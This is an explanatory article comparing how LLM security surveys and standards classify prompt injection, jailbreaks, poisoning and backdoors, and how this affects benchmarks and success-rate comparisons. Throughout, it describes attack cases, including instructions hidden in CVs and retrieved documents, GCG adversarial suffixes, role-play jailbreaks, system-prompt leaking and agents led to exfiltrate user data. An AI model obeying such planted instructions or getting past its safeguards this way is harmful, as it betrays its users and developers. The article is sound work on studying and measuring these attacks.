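# Inconsistent attack taxonomies in LLM security surveys and their effect on benchmarks

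## What are the four attacks, and what is a taxonomy of them for?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next likely piece. With enough training, it can produce answers, summaries, working code and commands to other software. Companies build LLMs into email assistants, customer-service chatbots, search tools and agents (programs that let a model take actions, such as sending a message or editing a file). Attackers have found many ways to make these systems misbehave, and security researchers describe many of these attacks with four terms: prompt injection, jailbreak, poisoning and backdoor.

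Surveys and standards bodies sort the attacks into taxonomies, which are sets of categories with rules for what belongs in each. The taxonomies disagree on what the four terms cover. This disagreement could do damage, because people use the categories to build tests, label data and compare results, or it could be the harmless inconsistency found in any young field. Judging which is true requires some knowledge of how LLM applications work and how researchers measure attacks.

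### How an LLM application reads text

A typical application gives its model three kinds of text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, contains the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to act as a concise financial assistant. The user's message is u. Everything else is d: web pages, emails, retrieved documents, the output of tools such as a calendar, and notes saved from earlier conversations (the application's memory). The developer wants the model to follow s and u and to treat d as material to work on.

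However, the model receives all of this as one text. Applications usually insert the user's message and the documents into a template, which produces what *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) calls "one flat token stream" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers tag each part to show whether it came from the user or a tool. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style, even when the tag contradicts the style.

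Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers have largely fixed. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly built site runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post on the site of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the same fix does not work for LLMs. A database can receive the command and the user's text separately, so it never executes the text. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

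Model makers therefore rely heavily on training models to follow a ranking of whose instructions take priority in a conflict. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the makers' safety rules come first, followed by the developer's prompt and then the user's message. Tool outputs and retrieved documents have no authority.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can interfere with a model during its development or with the text it reads once it is in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses this distinction to classify attacks. It lists four capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, control of the model itself, the ability to query it, and control of outside resources it will read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides a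 system's life into eight stages, which shows tools and memory as separate entry points.

| When | Entry point | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Training data | Buy a web domain that a training dataset links to, and change the pages |
| Before deployment | Fine-tuning data (smaller sets of examples and ratings that adjust a trained model) | Slip altered examples in among those that many people contribute |
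| Before deployment | Weights (the numbers that a model has learned) | Publish a doctored model for others to build on |
| During use | User message | Type the attack in |
| During use | Documents and web pages | Edit a page that the application will fetch |
| During use | Tools | Write a misleading tool description, or control what a tool returns |
| During use | Memory | Get the application to save a passage that it will read again later |

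An attacker can move from one row to another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe one who begins as an ordinary user, alters a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and then uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access. The two periods are also harder to separate when a system keeps learning after its release.

### Working definitions

*Prompt injection* means attacker-written text in a model's input that overrides the instructions of the developer or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks an LLM to score CVs against a list of requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is indirect injection, because the attacker planted the text in material that the model reads. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in, for example to make a translation app write computer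 code. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 indirect injections.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training or rules should make it refuse. For example, a developer trains a model never to insult anyone. A user then asks for a comic scene in which a bad-tempered parrot greets the user by name, and the model insults the user through the parrot's dialogue.

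*Poisoning* is tampering with data that a model learns from. In one of NIST's real-world cases, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail's spam filter to try to change what it treated as spam. The filter was much simpler than an LLM, but it kept learning from new mail. *Retrieval poisoning* is tampering with the documents that an application looks up, and *memory poisoning* is tampering with its saved notes. The qualifiers matter because conventional poisoning affects the parameters that the model learns, whereas tampering with the documents can change an answer without changing the model. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a paper on one retrieval poisoning attack, makes this distinction.

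A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a model or system that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In NIST's example, an attacker makes an image classifier give a chosen label to any picture containing a small square of white pixels. Pictures without the square get their normal labels. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Poisoning the training data is one way to install a backdoor, but someone who controls the weights can install one directly.

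Not everyone accepts these definitions. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* drops its author's earlier view that jailbreaking is a subset of prompt injection.

The terms are hard to separate partly because they describe different aspects of an attack. Poisoning refers to what the attacker tampered with, and a backdoor is one possible result, so one attack can involve both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang deliberately avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive. They give the example of an indirect injection that arrives in a poisoned document, hides behind unusual characters, exposes the system prompt and then misuses a tool. A taxonomy can put such an attack in one category only if it sorts by a single question, called its *axis*, such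 as how the text arrives or what the attacker wants.

### What a taxonomy does for measurement

Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, so testers can only try a sample. The sample is usually a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results, which lets different people run the same test on different systems. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) describe three prominent benchmarks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. HarmBench covers 18 attack methods and 510 behaviours that an attacker might try to elicit. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect injection, and AgentDojo has 629 cases that test agents at work.

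A taxonomy, written or tacit, guides decisions about what belongs in each of these. A type of attack without a category may well get no test cases. Iyer and colleagues openly limit their taxonomy, drawn from 932 papers, to attacks on a model in use because, in their view, attacks on training require a fundamentally different threat model. Their search also found 414 types of training-phase attack, which they release with their data but leave out of the taxonomy. The choice is defensible, but a coverage figure based on this taxonomy doesn't measure coverage of training-data poisoning.

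Categories also define what the labels in a dataset mean. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found no standard set of categories in any of them. Some only mark each text as an attack or not, while others attach free-form names of techniques. Papers also name the same technique differently. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known method, GCG (an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply), under 29 names across 376 papers, so a researcher who counted names would mistake it for 29 attacks.

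Labels also matter when someone pools results. Suppose two benchmarks both claim to cover "prompt injection". One contains 100 web pages with planted instructions, of which 10 work, and the other contains 100 typed requests for forbidden content, of which 60 work. The pooled success rate for prompt injection is 35 per cent, which doesn't match the rate for either group.

That figure is an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The *judge* may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain words, or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function J, which takes a response R and the request P behind it and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. With one attempt at each of n requests,

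ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

and a different J can give a different rate from the very same responses. Precision alone does not make a good J. To borrow an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, one could define bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is exact, and it has nothing to do with safety.

What J should capture depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who attacks, with what access, against what, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a new drug with 65 per cent survival and an old one with 40 per cent. These figures don't show that the new drug is better if survival was measured after two years for the new drug and three for the old, however many patients took part. They argue that researchers often make the equivalent mistake when they conclude that an attack method that succeeds 65 per cent of the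 time is stronger than one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Two success rates can be compared only if they were measured with comparable goals, conditions and criteria for success.

One defence is a *detector*, a classifier that labels an input as malicious or benign before the model acts on it. Testers commonly report the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake. To calculate either share, someone must first decide which inputs are attacks.

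### A document in a search index

Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software compares the user's question with a store of documents and adds the few that match best to the model's input. For example, an office assistant might answer questions from a shared folder, to which a mischievous colleague has added a page about kitchen supplies. The page includes an instruction for the model to recommend a particular brand of tea. When somebody asks about the kitchen, the software retrieves the page and the assistant recommends the tea.

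The sentence is an indirect prompt injection because an attacker wrote it and it overrides what the developer and the user asked for. NIST also classifies planted documents as indirect prompt injection, although it calls the technique "knowledge base poisoning" and its glossary limits the term "poisoning" to attacks on training.

The colleague has also tampered with a data store that the assistant depends on, which is retrieval poisoning. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) and *ToxicRAG* both present attacks on document stores as poisoning and distinguish them from prompt injection. Those attacks mislead the model about facts, so a page falsely reporting that the office had voted for the tea would be a closer match than the colleague's page. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates the two categories mainly by where the attack enters. Poisoning inserts content before retrieval,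 and indirect injection delivers instructions through retrieved content, so the colleague's page does both.

Whether the tea page is a backdoor depends on how one views retrieval. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes a single document designed to be retrieved only when the question contains a chosen trigger, such as a celebrity's name. The paper calls this backdoor poisoning, even though the attacker never touches the model's training. The tea page, too, is retrieved only when someone mentions the kitchen. But every document in an index is retrieved for some questions and not for others, and it is hard to distinguish a trigger from ordinary relevance.

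Jailbreak looks like the worst fit, since no safety rule forbids recommending tea. But the word would apply if the tea were replaced with something the model should refuse to write. *Pandora* (2024) used planted documents to jailbreak customised versions of ChatGPT, and called the attack "RAG Poisoning". According to Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a planted document may serve as misleading evidence in poisoning, as context tied to a trigger in a backdoor attack, or as the carrier of an instruction in prompt injection. If the tea page worked on forty of a hundred questions, a tester would have an attack success rate of 40 per cent, but would still have to decide which attack to report it under.

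## What do the surveys and standards sort attacks by?

How a taxonomy classifies a case like the tea page depends on which property it sorts attacks by, and surveys and standards use many different properties. A librarian can shelve a book under French history and a bookseller can shelve it under paperbacks without disagreeing about the book. Much of the apparent disagreement about attacks on LLMs likewise comes from sorting them by different properties.

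### Seven axes

The simplest way to sort attacks is by *delivery route*, the way an attacker's text reaches the model. This is the difference between direct and indirect injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, makes finer divisions. Its 2026 entry on prompt injection, which Damianakis and Psounis summarise in an appendix, distinguishes direct input, retrieved content, tool output, tool connections and persistent memory. The tea page is retrieved content, and would be even if its request were far more harmful.

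Other schemes sort by the attacker's *goal*. NIST recognises four: stopping a system from working, corrupting what it does, extracting private information, and using it for things its makers forbid. Goals can overlap, so a scheme needs a rule for attacks that fit more than one. Iyer and colleagues count an attack as a bypass of safety training if it succeeds through what the model writes, and as hijacking if the model has to act. For example, getting a model to write instructions for picking a lock would be a bypass, while getting an agent to unlock a door would be hijacking.

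Attacks with the same goal and delivery route can still differ in *how the text influences the model*. For example, two emails might ask for the same file, one using a forged system message and the other a plea for help. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, sorts jailbreaks this way. So do Damianakis and Psounis, who call this axis "construction".

Another way to sort attacks is by the *stage of the model's life* at which they occur. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides jailbreaks into attacks during training and attacks during use. The training stage includes backdoors and "distillation attacks", in which an attacker builds an unrestricted model and trains a second model to imitate it. The use stage includes deceptive prompts, small changes to the input, and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. Hashemi Natanzi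 and Tang divide the same axis more finely, into eight stages.

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks mainly by *attacker access*. A white-box attacker can see or change the inside of the model, and might read its gradients (numbers that show how a small change to the input would affect the output) or retrain it on harmful examples. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the replies, and might fit a harmful question into a template, rewrite it in a cipher, or ask another LLM to write the attack.

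Access is easy to confuse with the *search method*, which is how someone found the attack. Wang and colleagues' survey of prompt injection (2026; also summarised by Damianakis and Psounis) separates handwritten templates from text produced by another LLM, a gradient calculation, repeated sampling, or an evolutionary algorithm. If a person typed the same string that a program had found, the two attacks would be identical but belong in different categories.

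The seventh axis is the *training failure* that an attack exploits. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on how developers train a chatbot. They first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then on a much smaller set of examples that mark some answers as helpful and others as harmful. The smaller set cannot cover everything in the larger one, so the model may have no safety training for requests in a rare language. This is called *mismatched generalisation*. Attacks can also exploit *competing objectives*, the conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm. For example, the model may put helpfulness first when a harmful request looks like a student's question. The third category is a lack of *adversarial robustness*, where the model has seen so few examples of a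 harmful request that a slight change of wording may alter its response. A fourth category covers mixtures. The difference between mismatched generalisation and a lack of adversarial robustness seems to be a matter of degree, since the first means no safety examples of a certain kind and the second means too few.

The tea page can be classified on six of these axes. It arrived in a retrieved document, was meant to promote a brand, and worked by plain instruction. The attack took place while the model was in use. The colleague needed access only to a shared folder and wrote the text by hand. The page fits no category on the seventh axis, because those categories explain failures of safety training and the page doesn't exploit any.

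The axes also require different evidence. The text of an attack is usually enough to work out how it is built, but identifying the search method requires the attack's history, and identifying the training failure requires a theory of why the attack works. Peláez-González and colleagues themselves write that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. Two careful people could therefore agree on an attack's delivery route and still disagree about which failure it exploits.

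### Eleven schemes side by side

Most published schemes use more than one axis. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu et al., 2026) sorts 272 studies with three linked taxonomies, of attacks, defences and model weaknesses. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) covers much more than attacks on a model, in four broad groups: prompt injection and jailbreaking, adversarial attacks, misuse by criminals, and the risks of autonomous agents that develop aims of their own. The last group need not involve an attacker. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, lists attackers' techniques under tactics, which are roughly the steps of an attack.

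The table covers eleven schemes, chosen for variety from academic surveys, standards and industry catalogues published between 2024 and 2026, so their proportions don't show how common each axis is in the literature. The last four rows are based on Damianakis and Psounis's summaries.

| Scheme | Main axis | Scope | Mixed axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Attacker access | Jailbreaks | Yes, with search method and the way the text works |
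| Peláez-González and colleagues | Training failure | Jailbreaks, through text or images | Yes, inside the categories |
| Li and Fung | None, only four broad groups | LLM security in general | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues | Stage of life and attacker access, as separate sortings | Jailbreaks of chatbots, multimodal models and agents | Mostly kept apart |
| Hong and colleagues | Attacker access, then technique | Text jailbreaks | Yes, though weaknesses have their own taxonomy |
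| Iyer and colleagues | Goal, crossed with the defence that the attack gets past | Attacks on a model in use | Yes, with delivery route and access |
| Damianakis and Psounis | How the text works on the model | Prompt injection | No |
| NIST | Goal, crossed with the attacker's capabilities | Attacks in training and in use | Yes |
| OWASP's entry on prompt injection | Delivery route, with spread and encoding | Prompt injection in applications, including jailbreaks | Yes, as separate descriptions of one attack |
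| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic, then technique | Attacks on AI systems | Yes |
| MLCommons | How the text works on the model | Jailbreaks in a single prompt | Yes, with search method |

Some of the mismatches come from differences in scope rather than in the axes used to sort attacks. Five of the eleven schemes cover only jailbreaks, so their lack of a category for poisoned documents is not an oversight.

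Mixing axes does little harm if a taxonomy records each axis separately. Under OWASP's approach, a single attack can be indirect, self-spreading and encoded at once. Problems arise when a taxonomy puts categories from different axes in one list, because the same attack can then fit several of them. For example, *Imprompter* uses disguised strings of tokens to extract personal data from chats, and Li and Fung discuss it under prompt injection, adversarial attacks and misuse. Each placement is reasonable, but anyone who counted the attacks in each group would count this one three times.

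### The largest crosswalk

In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, along with a crosswalk. They took 1,488 categories from 44 taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, and tried to place each one in PIAtlas.

PIAtlas has six classes. To derive them, its authors imagined an attacker whose request is fixed, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They then asked what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. Each answer became a class:

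- *Instruction manipulation* changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling the developer's orders. A bare command also belongs here.
- *Structural spoofing* changes the apparent source. The attacker lays out the text to look like a system message or the output of a tool.
- *Obfuscation* makes the text harder to inspect, through encoding, misspelling or translation.
- *Social engineering* supplies a reason to comply, such as a deadline or a claim to be the user's boss.
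- *Scenario framing* changes the situation, so that the model takes itself to be in a story, a game or a test.
- *Output coercion* restricts the response, for example by forbidding a refusal.

An attack gets every class that fits it, and short rules decide borderline cases. For example, a false claim to be an administrator counts as social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose and as structural spoofing if it uses a forged system label.

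Of the 1,488 categories in the literature that Damianakis and Psounis read, 779 (52 per cent) map to at least one of the six classes, which describe how an attack's text is built. The remaining 709 sort attacks by other properties, such as goal, delivery route or attacker access. Schemes that do describe the text vary widely in how finely they divide it. HackAPrompt, which grew out of a public competition, lists 29 techniques, while the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection has five.

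The crosswalk also shows that only 8 of the 29 schemes tabulated in the paper's main text have a category for structural spoofing. MITRE ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. At least five of the remaining 15 schemes, which are in the appendix, also have one, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a commercial detector. Across all 44 schemes, still only a minority have this category.

These figures need some care because Damianakis and Psounis, who did the mapping, were promoting a rival taxonomy. They set out to show that earlier work lacked their axis, and the choice of axis largely determines the result. The same exercise with a delivery-based scheme would have placed "retrieved content" inside the scheme and left "persona" and "encoding" outside it. Damianakis and Psounis checked how consistently their own classes apply to attack texts, but they did not check the categories of other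 schemes.

The mapping in the appendix can be loose. One scheme's category for mixed techniques maps to any of the six classes, and several of Cisco's categories were mapped by name alone because Cisco's report didn't define them. This weakens the finding that no category required a seventh class, because a category that fits badly can be placed under the closest match or left outside the taxonomy. The count also gives every category equal weight. BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injection, lists keylogging and cookie theft as separate goals, and each counts as much as all of jailbreaking in NIST's scheme.

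The 52 to 48 split is therefore only rough. The broader finding is much more reliable, because many of the decisions behind it are easy. For example, few people would say that "white-box" or "data exfiltration" describes how a text is written.

### One suffix under many headings

The GCG attack shows that surveys and standards can put the same attack under very different headings without any of them being wrong. GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a program that adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. As Yi and colleagues describe it, the program uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for each token in the string, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. It aims to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. It can also work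 on models other than the one used in the search, including commercial chatbots whose internals the attacker cannot see.

| Scheme | Where GCG goes | What the heading describes |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues, taxonomy | Attack generation | Search method |
| Iyer and colleagues, matrix | Safety bypass by obfuscation | Goal, and the defence that the attack gets past |
| Yi and colleagues | White-box, gradient-based jailbreak | Attacker access and search method |
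| Peláez-González and colleagues | Adversarial robustness | Training failure |
| Hong and colleagues | White-box optimisation, and "conditional compliance" | Attacker access, and a weakness in the model |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation, with output coercion | How the text works on the model |
| Li and Fung | Prompt injection and jailbreaking, and again under adversarial attacks | A mixture |

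GCG is a search method that produces a form of obfuscation, usually for a jailbreak. These descriptions are compatible. Iyer and colleagues record "GCG" and "adversarial suffix" as separate entries to distinguish the method from its product.

The entry for Hong and colleagues doesn't show that they classify GCG in two ways. They treat it as the standard example of white-box search, but they also cite the GCG paper under a black-box heading, for attacks that rely on a substitute model. Both placements make sense, because finding the suffix requires access to a model's internals, while using it on another model requires only the ability to send it text. A scheme that sorts attacks by access therefore has to specify whether it means the access needed to find the attack or the access needed to use it.

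Li and Fung write that suffixes like GCG's "blur the line" between prompt injection and older adversarial attacks on language software. Separating the axes removes much of the blur, but it doesn't explain their claim that GCG also supports poisoning during training. The procedure Yi and colleagues describe changes a prompt, not the training data. This looks like a disagreement about what the method does, and probably a mistake.

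The choice of axis changes the number of attacks in each category as well as the category names. Iyer and colleagues sorted the same 507 types of attack and attack-generation method in two ways. Their taxonomy follows how researchers study and publish attacks, and it places 316 types (62 per cent) under jailbreaking. Their matrix follows the attacker's goal, and it places 377 (74 per cent) under bypassing safety training. One reason for the difference is that search methods such as GCG have their own category in the taxonomy but are sorted in the matrix by what they produce. A reader who found the two percentages in separate papers might well conclude that the papers covered different attacks or that one count was wrong.

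### What a crosswalk can repair

Comparing how two schemes classify the same attack, when all the facts about it are agreed, shows whether they differ in their axes or their definitions. If they classify it differently because they sort attacks by different properties, they differ in their axes. If they sort by the same property, or use the same term, and still classify it differently, they differ in their definitions.

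A crosswalk handles the first kind well. It can show that one survey's "obfuscation" and another's "white-box attack" are not competing descriptions, and it can match categories that lie on the same axis. It cannot translate between axes, because knowing that an attack is white-box does not reveal how its text is built. Damianakis and Psounis therefore mark such categories as outside their taxonomy and go no further. Converting a count of white-box attacks into a count of obfuscated ones requires re-sorting the individual attacks, which is laborious but possible when researchers release their records, as Iyer and colleagues did for 6,366 mentions of attacks.

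Differences in definition, such as those for adversarial suffixes, are harder to reconcile. Iyer and colleagues, at the security company Palo Alto Networks, define an adversarial suffix as the string of tokens that GCG produces. The company published a scheme in 2025 with an equivalent category, which, as Damianakis and Psounis read it, covers an instruction placed before or after the user's input. A crosswalk that matched the two names would therefore group gibberish strings with plain-English instructions.

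Surveys disagree even on the boundary between "white-box" and "black-box" attacks. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, within limits that the operator can adjust, and changing those settings is enough to jailbreak some models. Yi and colleagues classify this attack as white-box. Hong and colleagues classify it as black-box but add that it is really "gray-box", since the attacker needs access to the settings but not the weights. All three labels describe the same amount of access. The surveys have no agreed rule for where white-box begins, so a more detailed crosswalk would not reconcile the labels.

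The four main terms of LLM security have the same problem. Among the schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's appendix, one uses "data poisoning" for filling a conversation with false facts or misleading examples, while another uses "virtual prompt injection" for tampering with training data. By the working definitions, the first is prompt injection and the second is data poisoning. In Mao and colleagues' example of an agent jailbreak, a user asks a shopping assistant for twenty apples, and an attacker gets it to add ten bananas instead. By the working definition this is not a jailbreak, because adding bananas breaks no safety rule. A crosswalk that simply paired this category with another survey's "jailbreak" would hide the difference.

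## Where do surveys and standards draw the line between prompt injection and jailbreak?

"Prompt injection" began in 2022 as a name for a vulnerability in applications. "Jailbreaking" spread a few months later, when ChatGPT users found ways around its filters. Surveys and standards have since related the two terms in at least six ways. Some of the differences only change the category an attack is listed under, while others change the attack's name.

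### How the two terms developed

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would ignore a developer's instruction to translate a text if the text contained a different instruction. He was the first person to publicise such attacks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He used it for attacks that were possible because developers joined their own instructions and the user's text into one string, as careless web developers do with database commands and user input.

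Willison has since credited an earlier use of the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wondered in May 2022 whether something like SQL injection would work on services built on GPT-3. The tweet suggested getting the model to repeat its original instruction. So the earliest known example of prompt injection was system prompt extraction, which at least one recent taxonomy does not count as injection.

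Willison's 2022 post also describes an attack that would now fit both terms. A recruitment startup ran a Twitter bot that replied positively to anyone who mentioned remote work. Users soon took it over, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The attack overrode the developer's instructions and produced output that safety training might well make a model refuse.

The term "jailbreak" came into use with ChatGPT. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) recounts that users reported soon after ChatGPT's release that they could get round its filters by "jailbreaking", typically by describing an imaginary scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions.

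Meanwhile, researchers were widening "prompt injection". Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two attacks by a malicious user: *goal hijacking*, which makes the model print text of the attacker's choosing, and *prompt leaking*, which extracts the application's instructions. Greshake and colleagues then pointed out that the attacker doesn't have to be the user, and introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. They described the older kind, which the user types, as attacks that "circumvent content restrictions or gain access to the model's original instructions", so their description included what ChatGPT's users were calling jailbreaking.

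*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) avoids distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking by calling both "prompt hacking". It reports on a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In most of the ten challenges, they had to make an application abandon its task and print a set phrase. In others, they had to make it reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff later wrote on Learn Prompting that there had been no clear, agreed definitions to use when writing the paper.

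In March 2024, Willison tried to separate the terms in a post called *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. It defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat safety filters built into the model. Willison argued that an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins text in this way. But Willison also doubted that the usage could still be corrected, and the surveys published since then suggest that this doubt was justified.

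### Six rules

Two standards, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, also classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the security vendor Pillar Security. The post is a second-hand source, but its account of OWASP fits Damianakis and Psounis's summary, in which the 2026 entry also covers jailbreaks.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey outside the comparison set, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreak by what the attacker disguises. The table lists its rule with the others.

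| Rule | Who uses it | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, according to Pillar Security | The wider category | A form of prompt injection |
| Route | Iyer and colleagues | Instructions that arrive through outside data, such as web pages, files or tool descriptions | Prompts that get past safety training to produce harmful output, normally typed by the user |
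| Target | Willison; Learn Prompting | An attack on the developer's instructions | An attack on the model's safety mechanisms |
| Overlap | Damianakis and Psounis | Attacker's text that overrides the instructions of an application or user | An attack on safety training, to get content the model learned to refuse |
| Single class | Li and Fung | Input meant to override the intended prompt or the safety rules | A "closely related and often overlapping" attack on the safety rules |
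| Disguise | *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* | User input that poses as a system-level instruction | A harmful request that poses as a harmless one |

The target and overlap rules use similar definitions but differ over whether an attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. Willison falls somewhere between them, since he separates the terms in the 2024 post but concedes "a lot of overlap".

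### Four test cases

The rules agree on many attacks, so it helps to try them on cases that differ in a few specific ways:

- *Role-play.* A user asks a model with no system prompt for harmful content, presented as part of a story. The attack defeats safety training but overrides nobody's instructions.
- *Prompt leak.* A user gets an application to reveal its confidential system prompt. The attack overrides the developer's instructions, but the text it obtains is usually harmless in itself.
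- *Data theft.* A web page makes an agent send the user's private data to an attacker. The attack overrides the user's instructions and arrives from outside.
- *Planted request.* A web page makes a model produce harmful content. The attack overrides instructions, arrives from outside and defeats safety training.

Labels in italics are inferences from a source's definitions.

| Source | Role-play | Prompt leak | Data theft | Planted request |
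|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, according to Pillar Security | *Jailbreak, within injection* | Not settled by the rule | *Injection* | *Jailbreak, within injection* |
| Iyer and colleagues, taxonomy | Jailbreak | Information disclosure | Injection | *Injection* |
| Willison | *Jailbreak* | Injection | Injection | *Both* |
| Learn Prompting | Jailbreak | *Injection* | *Injection* | *Injection* |
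| Damianakis and Psounis | Jailbreak | Injection | Injection | Injection, *and also jailbreak* |
| Li and Fung | *Jailbreak, in the single class* | *Direct injection, in the single class* | Indirect injection, in the single class | *Both, in the single class* |
| *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* | *Jailbreak* | Injection | *Injection, if the text poses as an instruction from the system* | *Depends on the disguise* |

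NIST classifies planted documents as indirect prompt injection, so it would give the data theft the same label as the others. Most surveys that cover only jailbreaks have no need to distinguish them from prompt injection. Mao and colleagues are a partial exception, because they use "jailbreak" for the case of the shopping assistant that buys unwanted bananas, which is an injection under the target and overlap rules.

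### How well the rules work

Classifying jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection keeps the taxonomy simple. Pillar Security's post criticises this classification but grants that it has some logic, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. It also suits many products. Willison notes that chat applications often put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and that ChatGPT's image generator had many such restrictions. An attack that gets past one of these rules is an injection and arguably also a jailbreak. A developer securing such an application would lose little by treating every jailbreak as an injection.

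This does not hold for the role-play. The model has no system prompt and the attacker is the only person giving it instructions, so the attack has nothing to override. Counting it as injection means widening "injection" to cover any input that makes a model misbehave. People can define the word that way, but it then no longer refers specifically to the fault Willison was naming, that applications mix trusted and untrusted text.

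When attacks are sorted by route, their labels are usually easy to check. The route also gives some indication of who is harmed. Greshake and colleagues observed that prompt injection had mostly involved people attacking their own session with a model, whereas planted text lets a stranger attack someone else's. Sorting by route gives sensible labels to both the role-play and the data theft.

However, the rule excludes the example that gave prompt injection its name. A user who types a contrary order into a translation app is interacting with it directly, so the attack cannot be an injection. Iyer and colleagues classify such attacks as "instruction hijacking", a type of jailbreaking, and cite the HackAPrompt paper for it. But most of HackAPrompt's challenges only required a model to print a harmless phrase, which no safety rule forbids. Calling that a jailbreak is odd, especially since Iyer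 and colleagues define jailbreaking as bypassing safety alignment to produce harmful output.

They also do not apply the route rule throughout, and evidently label many attacks by route but others by goal. They put system prompt extraction under information disclosure, a category they define by goal, even though a user who extracts a system prompt also interacts directly with the model. Their jailbreaking category also includes 36 types of unauthorised execution and abuse of an agent's powers. Their reference for that group is the InjecAgent paper, whose attacks they classify elsewhere as indirect injection.

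Greshake and colleagues describe a harder case for any route rule, which they call user-driven injection. An attacker persuades someone to copy text containing a hidden instruction from a website and paste it into a chatbot. The user enters the text directly but is the victim of the attack. A strict reading of the route rule would classify this as a jailbreak, and so lose the information about victims that made the rule attractive.

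Willison argues for sorting attacks by target because prompt injection and jailbreaks threaten different things. The usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and in March 2024 Willison knew of no real case in which one had helped somebody commit a serious crime. The harm from an injection depends on the application. A translation app tricked into talking like a pirate does no damage, but an assistant with access to email might forward confidential sales figures to a stranger. This comparison of harms was a judgement about the models of early 2024. Jailbreaks of more capable models could be much more dangerous, but the two attacks would still threaten different things.

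This rule is easy to apply to the first three cases in the table. Its main weakness is that outsiders often can't tell which target an attack has hit. Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses to give tax advice, and a customer talks it into giving some. This is a jailbreak if the refusal came from the model's training and a prompt injection if it came from the system prompt, but the customer types the same words and gets the same answer either way. Even for someone who can see everything, the targets are not fully separate, because model makers train models to obey system prompts. Overriding a system prompt therefore defeats some of the model's training, though not its safety training in particular.

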